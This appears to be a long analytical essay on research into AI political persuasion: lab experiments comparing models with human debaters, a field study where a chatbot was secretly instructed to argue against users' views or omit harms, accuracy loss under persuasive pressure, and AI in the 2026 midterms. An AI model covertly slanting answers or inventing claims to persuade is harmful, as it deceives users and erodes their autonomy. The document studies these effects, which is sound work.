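Kapoor and colleagues define the marginal risk of open release as the increase in risk over what closed models and older tools already allow. They checked seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. The study of disinformation examined neither existing defenses nor evidence of added risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such gaps leave a study insufficient to show that open models increase the danger, but don't make it wrong. For propaganda, the marginal risk today depends on whether a cheaply retrained open-weight model persuades about as well as the best closed ones, and on whether closed services turn propagandists away in practice.

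The fear about starting accounts depends on what companies do after downloading a model. Wang reports that some firms tried to remove pro-government bias from a DeepSeek model, sometimes without success, and that others did not try. Censorship has not deterred adopters worldwide, according to ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026). Commercial users may have no reason to care. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* names Airbnb and Uber among the firms that use Qwen, and few people are likely to ask a travel or taxi company's software about the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown. A count of products built on a model therefore overstates its influence on belief unless people use those products to learn about the world.

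It also matters whether corrections work. Interpretic AI both measured the censorship and supplied the correction, and as of November 1, 2026, nobody appeared to have independently repeated its measurements. A correction might restore answers about Tiananmen but leave a slant on subjects that nobody tested.

Finally, a state may have less control over the accounts its models start with than the worst examples suggest. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of politically sensitive questions to Chinese, American and other models in several languages. When asked whether China violates human rights, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash answered yes and pointed to documentation by the United Nations and others. If models made under the same government differ this much, a company can get a franker account by building on a different one, provided that someone there thinks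 to compare them.

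## How persuasive models are in experiments, and what makes them so

The arguments about control all depend partly on how well language models persuade. Four large studies from December 2025 and 2026 tested this, mostly on political questions. In each, people moved toward the position that researchers told a model to argue for. The researchers also varied the models' training and instructions and compared models with human persuaders, which gives some idea of what causes the effect.

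### How far one conversation moves people

The largest of the four is *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, the study by the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI systems) and several universities. Across three experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 76,977 adults talk with one of 19 models about statements from a politically balanced list of 707. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. The conversations moved people an average of 9.4 points on the 100-point scale toward the position the model argued for, and moved those who had disagreed at the start 15.2 points.

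Part of the persuasive effect comes from the back-and-forth of conversation. Some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of chatting. A message by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with it moved people 3.6 points more than the message did.

Presidential candidates are a harder test of persuasion than many policy questions, because most voters already have a view of the candidates but may have given little thought to the policies. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran this test in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, published in *Nature*. About two months before the 2024 US election, 2,306 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The researchers told the model to be respectful and stick to facts, and participants knew that it would try to persuade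 them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward Harris, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points toward Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* gives the shift toward Trump as more than two points. The 3.9-point shift is much smaller than the British results, but about four times the effect of the campaign adverts that researchers tested during the 2016 and 2020 elections.

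The same team found much larger effects before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland, where models moved opposition voters by about 10 points in samples of 1,530 and 2,118 people. The biggest shift came in a 500-person test on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*.

One explanation is that people's views shift more on subjects they know less about. By 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but few had probably thought much about the regulation of psychedelics. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew little about. In the *Nature* study, too, the views of people who were less informed about politics shifted the most. But familiarity was not randomly assigned, and the three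 countries differ in many other ways, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

### Models against adverts, canvassers and debaters

The advert figures in that comparison came from older studies with different participants. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested a campaign video and several models in the same experiment. Their two experiments had 19,145 participants in total and covered seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

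One question was whether illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video of a person arguing that they should, some chatted with a model that argued the same, and a comparison group watched an unrelated video. The campaign video raised the share of people in favor by 13.5 percentage points, and the models raised it by 20.3 on average. (These are yes-or-no figures, not points on the 100-point scale.)

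The other question was whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. A technical fault left a blank page where the campaign video should have played, so the researchers took the video's effect from their own earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. The video's estimated effect was 5.9 percentage points, compared with 13.6 for the models.

But a chat takes much longer than an advert. The models in the first experiment typically wrote 614 words per conversation, while a one-minute video has time for perhaps 150. The result is useful to a campaign choosing between the two, but it doesn't show that a model argues better than a person given the same opportunity.

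*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations between October 2025 and May 2026. The 6,923 participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or a model. Most of the conversations were about ten UK policy statements. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, 19 canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 debaters. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

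| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | Lead of the models over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary crowd workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The effects in the table are measured against a group that chatted with a model about something non-political. None of the 275 crowd workers, tournament performers and debaters had an estimated effect above the models' average. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% of those who talked with a model ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked with a human persuader, depending on the persuader's group.

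Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching in two four-hour sessions with a tool built around the model that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the model would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by about one point, which could be chance.

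In the study's last experiment, 18 of the fundraising firm's canvassers competed with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to raise real money for Save the Children, a charity for which the firm had previously raised more than £800,000. After the conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is easy, so the result may not hold for large or regular donations.

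The format probably helped the models. Canvassers usually work face to face, where voice and manner count, but here they could only type. They were not allowed to paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the models' lead might not hold against a friend or doctor whom the person already trusts.

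### Why older studies found a draw

Research up to the middle of 2025 suggested that models and people were about equally persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 estimates from seven studies that compared the two directly, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09. If a standard deviation is about 25 points, as in the earlier worked example, even the top of that range is a little over two points, compared with the models' 8.2-point lead over ordinary crowd workers in the 2026 contest.

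The older experiments mostly tested single messages or early models rather than conversations with recent ones. Seven of the 12 estimates came from messages that people could not reply to, and five came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which date from before or around ChatGPT's launch. GPT-3 could write a decent paragraph in favor of vaccination, but it could not sustain a ten-turn argument about tax policy. The British study's comparison of messages with conversations suggests that switching to conversation would by itself have added a few points.

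The switch to conversations can't be the whole explanation, because some of the older experiments used them too. Two of the largest estimates in the meta-analysis come from an earlier study by Chen, Kalla, Le and others, in which a Claude model chatted with people about politics and did no better than campaign material. Chen and colleagues later found a clear advantage with newer models and a nearly identical setup, so something about the models had probably changed as well.

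The average also combines very different results. Hölbling and colleagues estimate that about three-quarters of the variation between the 12 estimates reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance. When they analyzed model, format and topic together, they found conversations more persuasive than single messages, but they warn that 12 estimates are too few to separate the effects of the three factors reliably.

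### Size, training, instructions and personal data

The British study tested what makes a model more persuasive. The table shows how many points each change added to the persuasive effect on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pre-training | 1.6 |
| Post-training on 9,000 successful conversations (open-weight models) | 0.3, possibly chance |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
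| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (closed models) | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's own changes to GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 | 3.5 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Model size increased persuasiveness most clearly when Hackenburg and colleagues had given all the models the same post-training. Among AI companies' finished products, size and persuasiveness were not reliably linked. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 or xAI's Grok-3, both of which are thought to be considerably larger. An older GPT-4o, apparently of the same size, moved them by 8.6. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed between the two versions, but the change added more persuasiveness than they would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. A company can therefore make a widely used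 chatbot much more persuasive with an ordinary update, perhaps without meaning to.

Personal data mattered less than worries about "microtargeting" suggest. The researchers added people's stated views to the prompt and also trained models on details such as age, ideology and party. No version added more than one point. People seem to respond to the same arguments in fairly similar ways, so there is little to gain from tailoring them.

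The most successful of the researchers' own training methods used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies. They collected 56,283 conversations in which GPT-4o had tried to persuade participants whose attitudes they measured. They then trained a copy of GPT-4o on these conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the person, given the conversation so far. In the experiments, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one.

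The method chose among replies the persuading model had already generated and left the model's weights unchanged, whereas post-training with rewards usually changes them. It therefore also works on closed models, since anyone who can request a dozen replies can pick one of them. It helped closed models less, possibly because their replies to the same message are too similar for the choice to matter much.

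It helped small open-weight models a great deal. The smallest model the researchers tried it on was the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which can run on a good laptop. In an earlier version of the paper, Hackenburg and colleagues report that this model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched or exceeded that of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The disagreement over open release depends partly on whether cheap open-weight models can persuade about as well as the best closed ones, and on this evidence they can come close.

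However, the laptop model relied on a reward model to choose its replies. That reward model was a version of GPT-4o trained on tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants. A propagandist who downloaded Llama would get neither the reward model nor the conversations. The AI Security Institute doesn't share most of the transcripts from the 2026 contest, partly because people could use conversations labeled with their results to train persuasive models. But if somebody published a reward model, others could use it with any model they liked.

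### Do models win by supplying more information?

The leading explanation for this is that models give people more factual claims than human persuaders can. In the British study, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked better than the seven other instructions. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as it could worked better than two methods from political psychology: moral reframing, which puts an argument in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on sharing experiences and listening without judgment.

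The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points in persuasive effect. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across everything they tested, and 75% among AI companies' finished products. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues similarly found that their models became much less persuasive when they weren't allowed to use facts.

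The contest with experts included a more direct test. The debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each one, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. So Hackenburg and colleagues had another group of participants talk with a model limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). The number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of the strength of the model's arguments and of how much they had learned also fell, by more than their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the chat or felt understood.

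This is good evidence that speed and length matter, because participants were randomly assigned to the fast or slow model. It is weaker evidence about claims, because the slow model both wrote less and kept people waiting, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. People didn't give up on the slow model, though, since their conversations lasted about as many turns as those with the fast one.

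The paper's figures also suggest that the persuasive effect of a claim varies. Coaching increased the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies that they ended up making between four and five. The slowed-down model made about 12 but was no more persuasive than the debaters. Going from 12 claims to 37 added 4.2 points, or about 0.17 per claim, little more than half the rate in the British study. Each additional claim probably adds less than the one before, and the debaters must have made up for having fewer claims in some other way.

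Chen and colleagues compared the British study's information instruction with a plain instruction to persuade and found no difference overall. This is a more serious problem for the simple version of the account. The table shows the percentage-point increase in the share of people taking the model's side for the four models in their second experiment.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information instruction |
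|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |

The instruction cut GPT-5's effect nearly in half, and GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in the first experiment, falling from 17.1 to 12.7. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain, because in the first experiment they were under one percentage point, well within the range of chance.

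To find out why, the researchers had a model rate 4,790 of the conversations for their use of ten strategies. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than the rest. Calls to action, such as urging the person to sign a petition or phone their state representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 made them unusually often under the plain instruction. But a model may suggest a petition because the person has already been persuaded, so the calls to action may not have caused the shifts. The researchers treat this part of the analysis as exploratory.

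Chen and colleagues rated how prominent sources and numbers were and did not count claims, so their results don't directly contradict the British count. Telling a model to use information also doesn't necessarily make it produce more claims, particularly if it is a newer model that already supplies plenty of facts without being told to. For such a model, the instruction might mainly displace other effective techniques. With the plain instruction, the models appealed more often to fairness and other moral values.

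The methods that change people's opinions may also differ from those that get them to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers in which conversations dense with information were less effective at getting people to take political action. For the charity appeal, they replaced the general instruction to provide information with one to explain what a donation would achieve. The quantity of information is probably a large part of why models persuade better than people in text, but increasing it doesn't work for every model and every purpose.

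### Accuracy falls as persuasion rises

If factual claims help a model persuade, it matters whether they are true. Hackenburg and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o with web search to score the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations in their study on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored 81% of them above 50, the cutoff for counting a claim as accurate. Professional fact-checkers also scored a sample of the claims and mostly agreed with GPT-4o.

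The changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower the share of their claims that were accurate. With the information instruction, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 56% and 70% in one experiment and 72% and 82% in another. OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, which made it 3.5 points more persuasive, reduced accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Choosing replies with the reward model reduced it by 2.2 points.

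The researchers also estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instruction, training and personal data would produce an effect of 15.9 points on average and 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. Such a model would make 22.5 checkable claims in a conversation of a few minutes, and 30% of them, or nearly seven, would be inaccurate. The average model in the study made about one inaccurate claim per conversation.

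David Rand, a senior author of both December papers, suggests that a model under pressure to keep producing evidence runs out of good material and starts making things up. If he is right, the false claims are a by-product and don't make the model more persuasive. The British study offers some support for this. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use invented information, it made more false claims but didn't become more persuasive. But the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so this was a weak test of how persuasive a model could be if it lied more.

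Persuasion and accuracy don't always trade off. Among models with identical post-training, the larger ones were more persuasive and more accurate. Post-training on successful conversations raised accuracy by almost five percentage points and left persuasiveness unchanged. The trade-off seems to come from pushing a model to make more claims than it can get right, and a developer could avoid some of it by building a more knowledgeable model.

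In the election study, models made inaccurate claims even though the researchers had told them to stick to facts. In all three countries, models arguing for the right-leaning candidate made more of these claims than models arguing for the left-leaning one. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, think this may reflect imbalances in what the models know. A controller who wanted an honest advocate for each side might therefore get one that was less honest than the other.

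In the contest with experts, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false, so it offered little protection against false claims.

### How long the effects last

In two studies, a few minutes of conversation still had part of its persuasive effect a month later. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study, and about a third of the effect remained in the election study, according to Vargiu and Nai.

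The longest follow-up comes from the contest with experts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again, five to ten months after they had discussed them. Among the 2,782 who answered, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. The charity appeal had no detectable effect after four and a half months, whether a person or a model had made it.

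Most of the loss seems to happen early. If attitudes lost 60% of the remaining shift every month, almost none of it would be left after ten months, but about 14% was. These figures come from different studies with different models, so the comparison is rough. Still, a shift that lasts this long makes it unlikely that participants were just telling researchers what they wanted to hear, because few people would keep that up for ten months.

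The follow-ups also suggest a value for *r*, the share of a shift that survives until the next relevant answer in the simple model of repeated influence. If someone discussed the same policy with the same slanted chatbot once a month, *r* would be about 0.4, and the shift would level off at roughly 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. Monthly repetition would therefore mostly maintain the shift and add only moderately to it. More frequent conversations could add more, but the calculation assumes that later conversations are as persuasive as the first, which none of these four studies tested.

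## Whether the effect carries over to ordinary life

In those experiments, researchers chose the topic and paid people to discuss it. In November 2026, Velez and colleagues posted the results of a field experiment that tested a persuasive chatbot in conditions much closer to ordinary use. Campaigns and propagandists have also been trying AI on the public, but their results are harder to interpret.

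### Eight weeks with a secretly instructed chatbot

The researchers emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, inviting them to use a general-purpose assistant that the team had built. It could search the web and write code, much like ChatGPT. It ran on DeepSeek V3.2, with Claude Sonnet 5 as an option. Participants used it for four weeks to get to know it, doing tasks such as planning trips. The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for the next eight weeks:

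- 1,422 people used a version with a secret instruction to argue against their own view of universal basic income.
- 1,106 people used the unmodified chatbot.
- 632 people used the unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

The secret instruction was mild. The model was to mention basic income in passing, and add one or two sentences for or against it, if a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if the subject didn't fit.

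After eight weeks, the secretly instructed chatbot had moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or a twentieth of a point on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On the yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secretly instructed chatbot shifted answers by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

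The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its 95% confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, and it is statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which checks for movement in one direction. The researchers had committed to that test in advance. For the yes-or-no question, the interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points, so the data are compatible with either no change or a shift that would decide many elections. The three-question scale is more precise and rules out a covert effect anywhere near as large as that of the open conversation.

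### Why the covert effect was so small

Basic income rarely came up, though the researchers had picked it partly because many everyday subjects lead to it. They had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They added an economics news story to every participant's daily digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention. The chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

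More heated subjects would have offered fewer opportunities for persuasion. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the platform, immigration in 0.3% and the war in Iran in 0.7%.

Rarity is only part of the explanation, because people who did receive the arguments still moved much less than people who had the open conversation. The secret instruction raised by 51 percentage points the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side. Dividing the average effect by that increase gives about 0.07 standard deviations for the people reached, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested many openings for persuasion also had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested few (1.87 against 0.78), but they were no more persuaded.

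The covert arguments were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences naming basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Forgetting may also explain some of the gap in effect, because people answered the survey moments after the open conversation but often weeks after a covert mention. Among people whose conversations offered an opening for the subject within a day of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 standard deviations. That group was not randomly chosen, so the figure is only suggestive.

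The models were able to persuade people in a separate test, where one assigned conversation about basic income shifted people's views by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

### What users made of it

People in the covert group rated the chatbot slightly higher than the comparison group did on trying to persuade them (by 0.13 points on a five-point scale) and on feeling biased (by 0.12 points). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They trusted it about as much as the comparison group did and sent about as many messages. But the researchers paid everyone $4 for each week with at least ten conversations, so the message counts are weak evidence of whether dissatisfied users would have left without the payments.

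Velez and colleagues warn that pushier persuasion is easier to catch, and people in their study did notice persuasive intent far more in the open conversation than with the covert chatbot. But a difference of an eighth of a point in these ratings shows up only when researchers compare hundreds of people with and without the instruction. The ratings also don't show whether anyone worked out what the chatbot was arguing for. A company might therefore consider the risk of detection small.

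The researchers list reasons the effect could be weaker or stronger in ordinary life. They chose a little-discussed policy on which opinions should be easy to move, paid people to keep chatting and added features that prompted economic questions. A real company would often find it harder to change opinions. On the other hand, the researchers used a restrained instruction in the system prompt and did no post-training for persuasion. Participants also had only four weeks to get used to the chatbot, and knew they were in a study that might show them persuasive material.

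The sample also had about three registered Democrats for every Republican. The researchers cancelled a second survey, planned for four weeks after the first, because the covert effect was so small. The experiment therefore can't show how long either shift lasted.

### AI in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated adverts in the 2026 US midterm elections, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Deck reports that groups affiliated with the Republicans were behind 90% of the adverts, whereas Tadepalli gives 90% as the Republican share of the spending. The Republicans lost badly, and Tadepalli counts the election as evidence for the sceptical view. Javaid (2026) judges the adverts a failure in the headline *AI-generated political ads didn't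 sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, though Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning to use the technology.

Neither version has much bearing on chatbots. An AI-generated advert is an ordinary advert made or altered with AI tools, and viewers can't talk to it. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports 164 such adverts found by early September and warns that this is an undercount. Researchers found them by following news reports and looking for AI disclaimers and AI-made visuals.

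The sums were also modest by American campaign standards. In the two weeks to October 11, the two sides spent $463 million on advertising in Senate races alone, based on the party totals in Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

Text-message chatbots resemble the experiments more closely. A campaign gives a language model approved material and instructions, and the model can hold thousands of conversations a day, as CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes. Some of these chatbots are meant to change voters' minds, while others mainly record what voters care about. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used one of these chatbots.

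Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, texted more than 1.1 million voters it had identified as undecided. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports that just over 10,000 replied, about 0.9%. Tadepalli cites a reply rate of 1.7% for another campaign.

Vector Political, a company that sells these chatbots, gives a higher figure. One of its partners said in NPR's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* that 5–10% of people respond. He also said the company had sent 2.5 million messages and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation per hundred messages. Both statements could be true if each person received several messages, or if many replies never became conversations.

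Most exchanges are short. The same partner says 10–20% of those who respond exchange ten or more texts. This fits a prediction by Ethan Porter, a disinformation researcher quoted in The Spokesman-Review, that outside experiments it would be "very hard to persuade people even to engage with these chatbots".

The method can still be useful to a campaign despite a low reply rate, because texts are cheap and door-knocking has a low success rate too. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and others that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. If that is right, language models have an advantage, but a much smaller one than the laboratory results might suggest.

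### Why election results can't settle it

The midterms had no comparison group, so we cannot tell whether the Republicans would have lost by more without AI adverts. The Republicans also held the presidency, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms. Campaigns tend to spend most where they expect a close or difficult race, which can make spending look useless even when it helps.

James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won the Senate race in Texas, although only 27% of the advertising money in the two weeks to October 11 was spent on the Democratic side. His win is therefore as much evidence that conventional advertising is ineffective as that AI is, and few campaigns would conclude from it that adverts don't work.

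Taylor won easily in Wisconsin after a chatbot texted more than a million voters on her behalf. Her victory is not evidence that AI persuasion works, because she was winning a lopsided race and only about 1% of the people texted wrote back. Treating the Republican defeat as evidence that AI persuasion fails makes the same mistake of judging persuasion by who won.

Tadepalli uses a better test, which is to look for a late swing that the polls missed, because the polls should already reflect the unpopularity of the president's party. Republicans did most of the AI advertising, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This is decent evidence against a large late effect of Republican AI adverts. But polls also go wrong when pollsters misjudge who will vote, and a four-point error could easily hide a one-point shift. The test also can't detect persuasion that happened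 before the last polls, because they would already reflect it.

### Influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert propaganda campaigns that used ChatGPT. According to Tadepalli's summary, the first report covered five operations, and none scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Many of the operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

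These operations failed because they lacked an audience, which supports Simon's view that getting attention is the hard part. They are weaker evidence of how persuasive the material would have been if people had read it. The first report also predates the conversational models used in the large experiments, and the operators it describes used AI to write posts rather than hold conversations.

OpenAI can report only the operations it detects on its own service, so its reports leave out propagandists who run open-weight models on their own machines. The operations it misses may also be more skillful than those it catches. The reports are therefore good evidence that cheap AI text doesn't create an audience by itself, but weaker evidence about the best a well-funded intelligence service can do.

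### Reach, effect and decay in one calculation

The field experiment and the text campaigns both had small effects, but for different reasons. A simple formula separates them:

average shift = share of people reached × effect on those reached × share of the effect that lasts.

The table applies it to a text campaign and to the secretly instructed chatbot, with effects in points on a 100-point scale.

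| | Text campaign | Secretly instructed chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share reached | 1.7% (reported reply rate) | 51% (measured) |
| Effect on those reached | 9.4 points (assumed) | 1.7 points (measured, then converted) |
| Share left after a month | 0.4 (assumed) | 0.4 (assumed) |
| Average shift | 0.06 points | 0.35 points |

The 9.4 points are the average effect in the large British experiment. Applying that figure to everyone who answers a campaign text is generous, because it assumes their conversations are as persuasive as those of people paid to take part. The 1.7 points are converted from the field experiment's effect of 0.068 standard deviations, assuming that one standard deviation is 25 points. The estimate of how much of the effect lasts comes from the laboratory follow-ups and may not apply to either case.

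Even on these assumptions, the text campaign moves the people it contacts by less than a tenth of a point on average. The chatbot's arguments are much weaker, but it reaches thirty times the share of people, so its average shift is more than five times as large. To match it, the text campaign would need a reply rate of about 9%, near the top of the range that Vector Political's partner gave. If the texts affect only the 15% of repliers who exchange ten or more (15% is an assumed midpoint of the reported range), the campaign's average shift drops to about 0.01 points.

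The first column is an average over people texted, and the second is an average over people who use the chatbot. If half of a country's adults used it (another assumed number), the average across all adults would be about 0.17 points, still well above the text campaign's 0.06. This supports the idea that a company running a popular chatbot has an advantage that campaigns lack, though the effect is small when the company is this cautious.

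### What the sceptics' conclusion leaves out

The field experiment covered one policy, but a company could slant answers on many subjects at once. People differ less on an average of ten opinions than on any single one, so ten small shifts in the same political direction would add up to a larger shift relative to the differences between people. If the ten opinions were unrelated and each moved by 0.034 standard deviations, their average would move by about 0.11 of its own standard deviation. If they were closely related, the increase over 0.034 would be much smaller.

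Delivering all ten at the experiment's rate would mean putting a political argument into about a third of conversations. That would be far more noticeable than one in thirty, and, as Velez and colleagues point out, outside auditors would have many more chances to spot the slant.

Years of use would probably add less than the worried view supposes, at least when the chatbot argues its side this rarely. The weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect was growing. In the covert group, the chatbot argued its assigned side to the average participant about once every six weeks. An earlier pilot on the same platform suggests that around 40% of a shift remains after six weeks, which is about the share that the laboratory follow-ups found after a month. So here too the shift would level off at less than twice the effect of one such conversation, however many years the use continued.

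The upper limit on the effect could be higher if people come to rely more on a chatbot over time. The effect was somewhat larger among participants who already trusted the chatbot (0.060 against 0.021 standard deviations), though that difference could be due to chance. Participants had only four weeks to become familiar with the chatbot, so the study didn't measure the effect of years of use.

The sceptics' case is weaker still for users who ask about politics themselves, because the chatbot doesn't have to wait for a chance to bring it up. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a week of US conversations with Claude in September 2026. Only 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, but 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues. At that rate, someone who has ten conversations a week (an assumed number) would have about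 thirty such conversations a year. They are probably concentrated, though, among people who follow politics closely, whose opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

The pilot suggests what happens when people do raise the subject. In July 2026, before the main experiment, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. For half of them, the researchers secretly instructed the model to argue that social media is good for mental health. For the rest, the model gave a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, five times the covert effect on basic income and nearly half the effect of the open conversation. The difference fell to 0.10 after three weeks and was no longer distinguishable from zero after nine.

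A covert slant can have a moderate effect when the conversation is already about the slanted subject, but the sceptics are right that conversations are seldom about any one political issue.

The pilot also provides evidence on omission, because the model was instructed to leave out the harms of social media unless the user raised them, and to steer web searches toward favorable studies. In the main experiment, the chatbot instead added arguments, and all the survey questions were about support for a policy. The pilot's slanted chatbot had its clearest effects on factual beliefs. Agreement that scientists consider social media harmful fell by 0.19 standard deviations and was still about 0.1 lower eight weeks later. Support for banning under-16s from social media fell by only 0.05, which could be chance.

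A controller might therefore change what people believe about the evidence more easily than their policy views, and an experiment that measures only policy views would miss that change. But the researchers did not register the pilot in advance. The chatbot was also instructed to make favorable arguments as well as omit information, so the pilot can't show how much of the shift came from the omissions.

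## Whether true claims persuade better than false ones

Experiments on matters of opinion, such as whether a city should cap rents, can't show whether a falsehood is harder to argue for than a truth. If it is, a controller who spreads falsehoods needs a model that is more skilled than an honest one, or that reaches more people, to have the same effect, and competition between models should move the public toward the truth. If truth has no such advantage, what the public believes depends largely on whose models people use.

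True claims might persuade better than false ones because they usually have more evidence behind them, and people respond better to strong arguments than to weak ones. But false claims might have the advantage, because a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing and someone in the middle of a chat can rarely check it.

### The study that raised hopes

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against the theory over three rounds, while a comparison group talked with the model about something unrelated. The arguments reduced belief by about 20% of its original rating, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs, and the effect was still there two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2%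 of the model's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

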